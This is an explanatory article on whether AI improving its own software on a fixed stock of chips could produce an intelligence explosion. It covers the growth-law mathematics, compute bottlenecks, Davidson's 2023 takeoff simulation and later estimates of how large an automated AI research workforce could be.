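# Software singularity in AI takeoff models: whether software progress on fixed hardware could produce an intelligence explosion

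## What a software singularity is and the equation behind it

A software singularity is a hypothetical form of growth in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them more productive at AI research, and progress keeps speeding up while the stock of chips stays the same. Software here means everything that determines what AI can do with a given set of chips: algorithms, data, code, training methods and ways of using a trained model. If this growth began and lasted, it would produce a software intelligence explosion, with years of AI progress compressed into months or less. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, credits the name to Tom Davidson, who in 2023 published a model of AI takeoff, the passage from AI that roughly matches people to AI far beyond them. Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers,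 use "software-only singularity" to mean much the same thing, faster-than-exponential growth that comes purely from AI adding to research labour, with computing power fixed.

The underlying idea dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (published in 1966). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

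*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that that word is too strong. A machine that can do all of AI research guarantees only that improvements feed back into research. Each round of improvement might still be smaller than the one before, because the easy ideas run out or because research needs some other input that the machine cannot supply. Most of the dispute over a software singularity is about the quantities that determine whether the rounds grow or shrink.

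### Why software could move faster than hardware

Good did not separate better programs from better computers in that argument. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI develops better AI software. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which makes each chip better. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips. All three raise effective compute, which is physical computing multiplied by the level of the software running on it.

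The loops differ greatly in how long one cycle takes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait for manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives examples ranging from seconds to design a better scaffold (the program around a model that supplies it with tools and instructions), to months to design a better way of pre-training a model, to decades to design a successor to EUV lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips. Some software advances are slow to take effect because they require training a new model, and a long training run can currently take three months or more.

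Expanding hardware also takes money and partners. New chip factories take a long time to build, and Greenblatt and Mallen add that multiplying the world's chip output would require a developer to work with companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Those companies would see what the developer's AI could do, and they and their governments would gain a say in what happened next. The software loop needs no additional chips, factories or power plants, so one company could in principle run it inside the data centres it already has. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's computing could support an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

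Theorists hold the number of chips constant to ask what software could do alone, though nobody expects the number to stay constant. Epoch AI calls the assumption conservative because any additional chips would run additional AI researchers. Software and hardware together could therefore produce accelerating growth even if software alone could not.

### The growth law

Most formal work on the subject borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Let A stand for the software level, meaning the amount of AI output that a fixed amount of computing yields, so that a doubling of A does the work of twice the chips. Let E stand for research effort. Then

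dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves. (A constant in front of the right-hand side sets the units. It has no effect on whether growth speeds up, and the equation above omits it.)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more parallel research effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the pace. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and spend time on coordination, which pushes λ below 1. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes" effect. At λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^0.7, or about 1.6.

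The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, the "fishing-out" effect. Its meaning is clearest when both sides of the equation are divided by A, which turns the absolute speed of improvement into a growth rate:

growth rate = (dA/dt)/A = A^(−β) E^λ

At β = 1, every doubling of the software level halves the growth rate a given team can achieve. For any β above zero, a constant team of human researchers would see its percentage gains shrink every year, so steady growth would require an ever larger team. Cunningham and colleagues note that traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors show this pattern.

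One way to measure A is to fix a level of performance and track how much training is needed to reach it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This implies that, by this measure, A doubled about every nine months. That is not enough to tell whether a singularity is possible, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing were also growing rapidly over those years.

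### How full automation changes the equation

Now suppose that AI does all of the research. The effort E is no longer a headcount that a company increases by hiring. It depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run and how good they are, and both depend on the software. In the simplest version, twice the software level gives twice the research effort:

E = kA

where k is a constant that reflects the fixed stock of chips. Substituting this into the formula for the growth rate gives

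growth rate = A^(−β) (kA)^λ = k^λ A^(λ−β)

Everything now hangs on the sign of λ − β. A higher software level makes further ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by a factor of A^β, and it enlarges the AI workforce, which raises the growth rate by a factor of A^λ. If λ is larger than β, the workforce effect wins and growth speeds up as software improves. Since β is positive, "λ is larger than β" is the same statement as

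r = λ/β > 1

The ratio r, the returns to software research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, whether or not the research is automated. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles the software level twice. A fully automated research force then grows fourfold, which is more than enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If r is one half, the same doubling of effort raises both the software level and the research force by only about 41 per cent, and software's growth rate falls.

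This gives three regimes:

- With r below 1, software still improves, but at a falling growth rate. Epoch AI, following the researcher Ajeya Cotra, calls this outcome "fizzle".
- With r exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. Economists call this a knife-edge case, as the slightest change in either exponent ends it.
- With r above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves. Cotra's word is "foom", and Cunningham and colleagues speak of self-sustaining acceleration, meaning acceleration without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

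Notation varies in this literature. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which differs from λ/β, though both cross 1 when λ = β.

The most doubtful step is E = kA. Chan and colleagues consider two kinds of software improvement. If running a model of a given ability takes less compute, the step is sound, because the same chips can run more copies. If training a model of a given ability takes less compute, the developer can train a more capable system with the same compute, and the equation then needs an assumption about how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to treat this gain as proportional. The better researcher could well be worth more than that, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not match one genius. Ord similarly objects that an equation in which A is efficiency models an explosion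 of AI labour, but not yet an explosion of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming smarter.

### A worked example

The following figures are calculated from the growth law and do not describe real AI systems. Suppose β = 1 and the software level first doubles six months after AI starts doing all the research. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

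| λ | r | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 6 months | 7.4 months | 9.1 months | about 15 years |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | about 23 months |

Ten doublings multiply the software level by about a thousand. All three cases start at the same pace and would be hard to tell apart during the first year, but the slowest takes nearly eight times as long as the fastest to complete those ten doublings.

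A λ of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which may seem at odds with the earlier point about researchers stepping on one another's toes. Some statistical estimates for AI research are that high, and Chan and colleagues use an average of 1.40 in one of their own calculations. The example does not depend on λ being this high. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, the doubling times would be exactly those in the bottom row, although r would be 2 instead of 1.4. The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between them determines how much shorter each doubling is than the last.

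### The infinity in the model

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the previous one. Infinitely many such intervals add up to a finite total of 6/(1 − 0.758), or about 25 months. In the model, the software level reaches infinity at that date, and the name comes from the mathematical term for such a point, a singularity. Ord recounts a starker version that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers themselves, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

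No real system could complete infinitely many doublings in a finite time. In the 25-month example, the first ten doublings take about 23 months, and all the later ones have to fit into less than seven weeks. By the sixty-first doubling, the model allows about one second to devise, test and deploy an improvement. The software would by then be about 10^18 times better than at the start, whereas Davidson and colleagues guess, very roughly, that physical limits allow an improvement of about 10^13 times.

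Ord turns the first of these difficulties into a general result. He calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, however short, then only finitely many rounds of improvement fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the software level stays finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot become infinite by a particular date. Chan and colleagues add that some research problems have to be solved in sequence, however much parallel labour is available, and that r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches its limits.

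The growth law can still be useful. An exponential curve describes bacteria multiplying in a dish well until they run short of food. Those who argue for a software singularity claim only that accelerating growth could describe a substantial period of AI progress before something stops it. How long that period would last is a separate question from whether r exceeds 1, and growth that stopped after three doublings would hardly count as a singularity.

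### When research needs more than thinking

So far the research effort E has included only thinking, but AI research also involves running experiments, which use chips. Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for a software singularity if experiments matter a lot and software progress does little to reduce the computing they need.

This requires separating three uses of computing. Training compute goes into the final training of a model that a company releases. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas, including the many trial runs that never become a product. Inference compute, which the constant k represented above, runs models that have already been trained, including any that do research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments 90 per cent. They found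 no data on how much inference compute AI companies devote to research.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another, and it determines how much a shortage of experiments would hold back a vast AI workforce. If a bakery hires ten times as many bakers but keeps the same ovens, it will bake somewhat more bread because the bakers can keep the ovens full day and night. But the ovens soon limit output, and hiring more bakers can't raise that limit. In this case σ is below 1. If the extra bakers could find ways to make bread without ovens, σ would be higher, and at 1 or above the ovens would set no absolute limit.

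Economists usually express this with the formula

output = [½L^ρ + ½C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

in which L and C are the two inputs, here with equal weights. Start with one unit of each, which gives an output of 1, and then multiply L by ten. With σ = 0.5 output rises to 1.8, and no amount of L will ever take it past 2. With σ = 1, where the formula becomes the square root of L times C, output rises to 3.2 and has no ceiling. With σ = 2 it rises to 4.3 (arithmetic).

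In AI research, L is AI research labour, C is experimental compute and output is the research effort E. If σ is below 1 and the number of experiments is fixed, E approaches a ceiling however many AI researchers the software can support. Because of this compute bottleneck, the first factor in the growth rate A^(−β) E^λ keeps falling while the second levels off, so progress slows even if r is far above 1.

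A slightly more general condition covers partial bottlenecks. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in the software level raises research effort by s per cent, where the simple model had s = 1. Growth then accelerates only if r × s is above 1, so if s is one half, r has to exceed 2. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition of this kind, in which s is the product of how strongly AI capabilities respond to better software and how strongly research effort responds to higher capabilities. The value of s can also change over time. With σ below 1, s falls toward zero as AI labour grows and the number of experiments stays fixed, so a feedback loop could begin above the threshold, accelerate for a while and then drop below it. With σ above 1, s rises toward 1 as AI labour grows, and the simple model becomes more accurate. The limit on experiments could also rise, since software that made each experiment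 need less compute would let the same chips run more of them.

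## Software progress in Davidson's takeoff model

Taken alone, the growth law describes a world in which AI does all the research from the start and nobody buys more chips. In an actual takeoff, AI would take over research task by task while companies kept buying chips and engineers kept improving them. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, put the same law into a simulated world economy where all of this happens together. The simulation can produce a software singularity, depending on its inputs.

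Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, published the work in June 2023. Epoch AI coded the simulation, called the Full Takeoff Model, and put it online. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also by Epoch AI, describes the site, where anyone can change the inputs and see how the results change.

### The distance to full automation

Davidson asks how many years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any work that a human brain does or that someone could do remotely, so even a plumber's job contains some, such as diagnosing a fault and choosing a repair. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they made this a priority. Automating a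 task also requires enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does it. On these definitions, AI at the 20 per cent mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output.

What moves AI from one mark to the other is effective compute, here the effective compute in the largest training run so far:

effective compute = spending on computing × computing per dollar × software level

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. If spending grows by 30 per cent a year, computing per dollar by 40 per cent and software by 40 per cent, effective compute grows by 110 per cent a year. Davidson states all growth rates as continuously compounded rates. The unit of effective compute is one FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer, performed with 2020 algorithms.

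Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to perform every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He derived this figure from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated training requirements by analogy with brains and evolution. Her median estimate was 10^35 FLOP for a somewhat weaker kind of AI, and Davidson multiplied it by ten. For comparison, the largest publicly known training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

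The effective compute gap is how much more effective training compute AI needs to perform 100 per cent of tasks than to perform 20 per cent. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, with anything from one to eight orders plausible. This is a judgement about how to weigh conflicting evidence. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Studies of human brain size suggest that a 10 per cent larger brain brings about 5 extra IQ points. If that relationship held for a tenfold increase (Davidson calls the extrapolation heroic), one or two orders of magnitude would be enough. The gap may also be small because it is difficult to automate only part of a job, so AI that can usefully do a fifth of the work may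 be close to doing all of it.

### How automation feeds back

At first, people drive most of the growth. Davidson assumes a "wake-up" once AI can readily automate about 6 per cent of tasks, after which governments and companies increase investment much faster. In the best-guess case, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap, and world spending on chips doubles about every three years. With human investment alone, crossing the gap would take about eight years by a simple calculation and about twelve in the full simulation, which includes further delays. The twelve years fall to about five when AI also does some of the work.

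AI takes over a task once someone has completed a training run large enough to produce a model that can perform it and there are enough chips to run that model in place of the people. In the simulation, the constraint is nearly always training rather than a shortage of chips for running models.

Better software helps research in two ways. It makes the next training run more effective, so the resulting model can take over more tasks, and it lets the same chips run more AI workers on the tasks AI has already taken over. Better hardware has the same two effects, but only after factories have made the new chips. AI also raises economic output, which increases spending on training runs.

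These effects start small. In the simplest version of the model, AI adds to the growth of software research in proportion to the share of tasks it does. Davidson's full-length version, *Takeoff speeds report*, estimates that AI contributes more than rising human investment once it does about 25 per cent of tasks. A footnote suggests that 35 per cent is more realistic because the remaining human tasks hold progress back.

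### The research equations side by side

Davidson applies the growth law to both software and hardware, with a separate r for each. The two also differ in how human researchers, AI and physical capital combine to produce the research input. In the equations below, L is human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, K is physical capital, and f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI performs.

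| | Software research | Hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| Research input, simplified | L^(1−f) × C^f | K^0.3 × L^(0.7(1−f)) × C^(0.7f) |
| Input that AI labour cannot replace | Physical compute for experiments (only in the full simulation) | Machines and equipment for testing materials and chips |
| Returns, r | 1.25, with a range of 0.8 to 5 | 5.2 |
| Growth of human research spending after wake-up | 25% a year | 17% a year |
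| Delay before an improvement takes effect | None | New chips have to be made first |
| Condition for runaway growth when f = 1 | r > 1 | 0.7r > 1 |
| Ceiling on resources | AI software researchers use at most 10% or 20% of world compute | Spending is at most 1% or 3% of world output |

The last row gives two figures for each ceiling because the published summary and the *Takeoff speeds report* differ. Spending on all AI computing also has a ceiling, which is 10 per cent of world output, but the simulated economy usually reaches full automation before spending gets that high.

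When f is 0, people do everything and the software equation reduces to L. When f is 1, it reduces to C, which is the assumption E = kA from the basic theory. In hardware research, equipment keeps its 30 per cent share even if AI does all the cognitive work.

The software equation in the table has no such share. It describes research as pure thought, and Davidson uses it to explain the mechanism. In the simulation, a fixed fraction of software research consists of running experiments on physical compute, which has the same role as laboratory equipment in hardware research. Because the input is physical compute rather than effective compute, better algorithms do not allow more experiments on the same chips. This is a pessimistic assumption about bottlenecks, since some software advances do reduce the compute that experiments need.

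The simulation also replaces simple multiplication with the constant-elasticity formula. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Epoch AI's mathematical account, gives three such functions, one each for software research, hardware research, and ordinary goods and services. At each step, the simulation uses their outputs to update the capital stock, the compute stock, and the level of automation, then runs the functions again.

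Davidson is not entirely consistent about whether the simulation accounts for experiments. The summary and main text of the *Takeoff speeds report* count physical compute as an input to software research, but according to a footnote on software doubling times, the simulation leaves out bottlenecks from experiments. If the footnote is right, software progress in the simulation is too fast near full automation.

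### Where 1.25 comes from

Whether a software singularity is possible depends on r, and Davidson had little evidence for its value. OpenAI had found that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, which is efficiency growth of 52 per cent a year. Research spending on computer vision, estimated from the number of people publishing papers and typical salaries, grew by about 20 per cent a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 2.5.

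Davidson then halved this estimate because ImageNet researchers could see immediately whether an idea worked, and Cotra had argued that progress toward something nobody has built before would be slower. The halving is a reasonable guess, but it moves r from well above the threshold to just above it.

The choice of research field matters as much. Spending on natural-language processing grew by 36 per cent a year. Using that figure instead of 20 per cent, and keeping the halving, gives an r of about 0.7, which is below the threshold (own calculation). This is not a better estimate, because it pairs gains in image recognition with spending growth in a different field. But it shows how weakly the data available in 2023 constrained r, and Davidson's range of 0.8 to 5 reflects that.

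The original uses different notation. Its r excludes the duplication of effort among parallel researchers, so the condition for a singularity with duplication is r × λ > 1, which is equivalent to λ/β > 1. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that historical data determine the product of r and λ directly, so assuming more duplication raises the implied r but doesn't change whether the condition is met.

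### What makes software run away

For a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human workforce, the conditions fit into one line. Let e be the share of software research that consists of experiments. If the inputs combine by simple multiplication, growth accelerates when

r × (1 − e) × f > 1

This extends Davidson's equations by modeling experiments in software research the same way they model capital in hardware research. It is more lenient than the full simulation, but it shows how the parameters trade off against each other.

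If AI fully automates research and no experiments are needed, Davidson's r of 1.25 is high enough for a software singularity, but 0.8 is too low. The estimate before halving, 2.5, is well above the threshold. The *Takeoff speeds report* finds that using 2.5 would bring full automation about three years closer and speed up takeoff. Davidson expects r to fall as software improves, so the relevant value is the one when AI takes over research, which could be well below today's.

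The more software research depends on experiments, the higher r must be for progress to accelerate. With r at 1.25, an experiment share of 20 per cent is enough to stop the acceleration. If experiments had the 30 per cent share that Davidson gives equipment in hardware research, r would have to exceed 1.43. So even under the lenient formula, the central estimate supports a software singularity only if research depends very little on experiments.

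The constant-elasticity formula is stricter still, because an input whose share starts small can become decisive. Davidson has no good data on how strong these bottlenecks are. His self-described wild guess is that unlimited AI labour without additional capital would raise world output about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. More AI labour alone could therefore increase hardware research enormously, but not indefinitely. If experiments limit software research in the same way, the acceleration lasts longer when AI labour can more easily substitute for experiments, and it may not start if substitution is harder.

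Ignoring experiments and holding f, the share of software research that AI can do, constant, growth on fixed chips can accelerate only if f exceeds 1/r. That threshold is 80 per cent at r = 1.25 and 40 per cent at r = 2.5. Below r = 1, even full automation is not enough. In practice f would rise, because better software trains models that can take over more tasks. Progress can therefore speed up well before AI reaches the threshold, as long as AI keeps taking over new tasks.

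Tasks that still need people limit progress in the same way that scarce equipment does. Davidson's example concerns the whole economy. If AI automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Unlimited AI labour on the automated half would multiply output by at most another four, for a total of 8-fold. With three quarters of tasks automated, the total increase lies between 4-fold and about 60-fold. The upper figures assume ρ = −0.5, which means an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two thirds. For half automation, the same calculation gives a maximum of 4-fold at ρ = −1 and 32-fold at ρ = −0.25. Nobody has measured this elasticity well, and a modest change in it can change the effect of partial automation several-fold.

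A runaway lasts longer if software can improve further before reaching a physical limit. Davidson assumes that returns worsen as software improves, so a singularity eventually turns into a fizzle. Suppose, for illustration, that r falls by an equal amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.25, it drops below 1 after a fifth of the doublings. If it starts at 2.5, this takes three fifths of them. With a limit of 10^13 times the starting level, as Davidson and colleagues roughly guessed in 2025, acceleration would end after a 400-fold improvement in the first case and about a 60-million-fold improvement in the second. With a limit of 10^5, it would end after 10-fold and 1,000-fold improvements. In each case software would keep improving afterwards, but at a falling rate.

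The effective compute gap determines how abruptly AI takes over research. If the gap is narrow, AI goes from doing a fifth of the work to doing all of it after a few doublings of software. Crossing a gap of one order of magnitude through software alone takes 3.3 doublings, and crossing four orders takes 13.3. In the calculation with human investment only, a gap of two orders of magnitude takes two or three years to cross, and a gap of four takes eight.

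A wider gap slows takeoff but can bring full automation sooner. If full automation still requires 10^36 FLOP, a wider gap means AI reaches the 20 per cent mark with less training, and so earlier. It then has longer to speed up the rest of the research. Davidson regards this as a trade-off between how soon AI takes over cognitive work and how suddenly.

### The sensitivity results

Davidson also moved each parameter from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. The training requirement for full automation affected takeoff speed most, followed in order by the effective compute gap, the penalty for running research in parallel, and the returns to software research. The next three were how much easier research is to automate than other work, how strongly unautomated tasks hold research back, and how far extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

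The returns to software research rank only fourth, even though they determine whether a singularity can happen at all. This is probably because the ranking covers only the period before AI can do 100 per cent of tasks. The pure software loop reaches full strength at about that point, so a large r matters most in the months afterwards. The ceiling on software matters later still, and it does not appear in the ranking.

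The parallel-research penalty ranks high because, when AI suddenly multiplies research effort, a stronger penalty makes software take longer to reach its new pace of improvement.

A lower training requirement speeds up takeoff, partly because it limits how wide the gap can be and partly because companies can still put a much larger share of the world's chips into one run. But it can also weaken the software loop, because fewer chips are in use when full automation arrives. Davidson warns that if the requirement is below about 10^28 FLOP, there might not be enough chips to run the number of AI researchers needed to speed up research by much. If it is 10^36 FLOP, the world could run roughly 10 trillion AI workers on the day it first trained one.

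That surplus could also bring automation forward. If a weaker model can match a stronger one by thinking for longer, companies could use their spare chips to give it that extra time. Including this in the simulation moves the best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier.

### Takeoff when the software condition fails

An r below 1 means that software progress slows down *if the number of chips stays constant*. In Davidson's simulation it does not stay constant, and software growth then depends on hardware growth. With AI doing all the research, the growth law settles at

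software growth rate = r/(1 − r) × growth rate of physical computing

If r is 0.8, software grows four times as fast as physical computing. If the world's computing doubled every two years, software would then double every six months. With r at 0.5, both would double every two years. So a software loop that falls just short of sustaining itself can still greatly amplify growth in physical computing, and if chip production accelerates, software accelerates too.

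Hardware research may well accelerate. Davidson's values give 0.7 × 5.2, or about 3.6, far above the threshold of 1. That figure may be somewhat high, because returns fell from 7.1 in the four decades before 2008 to about 4.3 between 2008 and 2018, and they may fall further before AI takes over the research. Even returns of 4.3 would keep the product well above 1, though the wait for new chips slows this loop.

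The *Takeoff speeds report* also allows for software and hardware progress accelerating together. In the simplified equations, this requires only that r for software plus 0.7 times r for hardware exceeds 1, so two terms of 0.6 each would be enough.

The starting speed matters too. Davidson supposes that 20,000 good researchers currently need two years to double the software level, and that a doubling becomes 100 times harder by the time AI can do all the work. The next doubling then takes 4 million researcher-years. If the first fully capable model took 10^32 FLOP and four months to train, a tenth of the training chips could run about 100 million AI researchers. They would supply 4 million years of work in roughly two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

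Suppose software first doubles in a month, and each later doubling takes longer, at the rate in the earlier worked example with r = 0.7. The first three doublings would still take less than four months, and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take about two and a half years. This calculation ignores the need for experiments, which could lengthen all of these times. But it explains why software doubling times in the simulation almost always fall below six months by the time of full automation, whether or not the condition for a singularity holds. Even if the condition fails and progress cannot accelerate endlessly, software could still make several years' worth of progress in one year.

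Conversely, a software singularity need not be fast in every sense, because each doubling only has to take slightly less time than the last.

### The three-year result

To allow for uncertainty, Davidson and Epoch AI ran the simulation 10,000 times, drawing each parameter's value at random from its range. The median time from 20 to 100 per cent automation was 2.9 years, compared with five years in the best-guess case. Including smaller gaps in the draws lowered the median to about four years, and including cases in which research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy lowered it further, to about three.

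| Years from 20% to 100% automation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation (median requirement about 10^36 FLOP) | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Lower training requirement (median about 10^31 FLOP) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own judgement in 2023 | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

These estimates date from 2023 and apply only if full automation arrives before 2100. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years from another run, so the median is not precise to the second digit. Davidson's own range is wider than the simulated one because a sudden jump in AI abilities could cross the gap almost at once, and practical delays that the simulation omits would slow most other cases.

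The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, likened the result to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but still not a slope to ski down. Nothing in the simulation jumps. The speed comes from growth rates that climb as AI takes over more of the work, as the median doubling times show:

| Years before full automation | Software | Computing per dollar | World output |
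|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

World output grows too fast in the simulation, as Davidson acknowledges, because companies put each new AI to work without delay. The first two columns are more relevant to a software singularity. Software and hardware accelerate almost in step, so the three-year figure reflects the combined effect of money, chips and algorithms and is not an estimate of what software could do alone.

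Davidson thought a software singularity was more likely than not, meaning that software progress alone would accelerate after full automation until the total output of AI had grown by several orders of magnitude. He expected AI far beyond human ability in less than a year. He also said this might not happen if software progress had become much harder by then, or if researchers had to wait for expensive experiments and training runs that last months.

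### What has changed since 2023

Davidson assumed that, before any speed-up from AI, software would double every two and a half years. That now looks slow, since the GPT-2 measure of Cunningham and colleagues gives a doubling time of about nine months. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because matching an old model is easier than approaching an ability nobody has built. Faster progress does not by itself imply a higher r, because research effort has also grown quickly, but it does weaken the case for halving the ImageNet estimate.

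The 2023 work also defined software narrowly, as the efficiency of training algorithms, and left out data. Davidson's later model with Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, includes in software progress data, fine-tuning, scaffolding and methods that let a model think for longer. It starts after AI has automated AI research and holds compute constant.

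There is now more evidence on experiments, but it has not settled how much the need for them limits software progress. If experiments use most of a developer's research computing, as the OpenAI estimate suggests, a model of software research needs to account for them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing at four AI companies and got conflicting answers from two versions of the same calculation.

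Other parts of the framework have lasted longer. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Epoch AI's later GATE model also took its training requirement from Cotra's method and divided research into tasks that AI takes over as effective compute grows. GATE therefore shares the 2023 model's least certain inputs, which are how much training full automation requires and how large the gap before full automation is.

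## The case that software alone is enough

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider whether progress would keep accelerating if AI took over all AI research and the stock of chips then stayed fixed, a question that Davidson's 2023 simulation left open. They think continued acceleration is "at least decently likely", but say they can't be confident either way. Chan and colleagues reached a similar view in September 2026. Their paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, but also Eth and Davidson, so the two works are not independent.

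The argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do every task in AI research.
2. Existing chips can run far more AI researchers than there are human ones, so software progress jumps to a faster pace.
3. Every software improvement lets the same chips run more researchers, or better ones.
4. If r is above 1, the pace keeps increasing without new chips.

Proponents expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI fully automates. Chan and colleagues point out that it is mostly digital, that success is often easy to measure, and that AI companies have unmatched data on how they do this research. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds in *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that companies can train models directly on small research tasks, such as getting a small model to learn faster, and can see from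 the score when an attempt is halfway to its goal. He thinks AI will have most trouble with decisions about very large experiments, which a company can run only a few times.

Chan and colleagues judge that AI's productivity gains are still below the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 per cent, almost double his earlier estimate.

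### How many researchers the chips could run

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

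Chan and colleagues set out a more explicit calculation. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the size of the workforce:

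10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

They allow for the token count per researcher-day being ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

The weak point is the number of tokens in a day's work, because the benchmark measures how much models wrote in eight hours but not how much they would have to write to match an expert's work in that time. Chan and colleagues explicitly assume that AI that matches experts will cost about as much to run as today's systems.

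Eth and Davidson warn that the earliest AI able to do all of the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. If the AI needed a thousand times as much thinking, Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million researchers would fall to 20,000. Even that would require OpenAI to devote all its inference compute to research, leaving none for customers. If research got a tenth of the compute, the workforce would be 2,000, no larger than the human one.

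Such a penalty probably wouldn't last. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a thousandfold disadvantage would disappear in one to three years. Some of the decline came from cheaper hardware, which would not help on fixed hardware, but Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial part to software. High running costs are therefore more likely to delay the software loop than to prevent it.

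Even 20 million AI researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster. Eth and Davidson put the doubling time of AI software at about six months in 2025 and guess that automation would shorten it to a month or two. They therefore already assume that most of the additional labour adds little, since a workforce larger by orders of magnitude speeds up progress only three- to sixfold. Chan and colleagues support the idea of a large speed-up by arguing that progress would slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. But the comparison is lopsided, because a company that gained millions of researchers would not have enough chips for them, while one that lost most of its researchers would have chips sitting idle.

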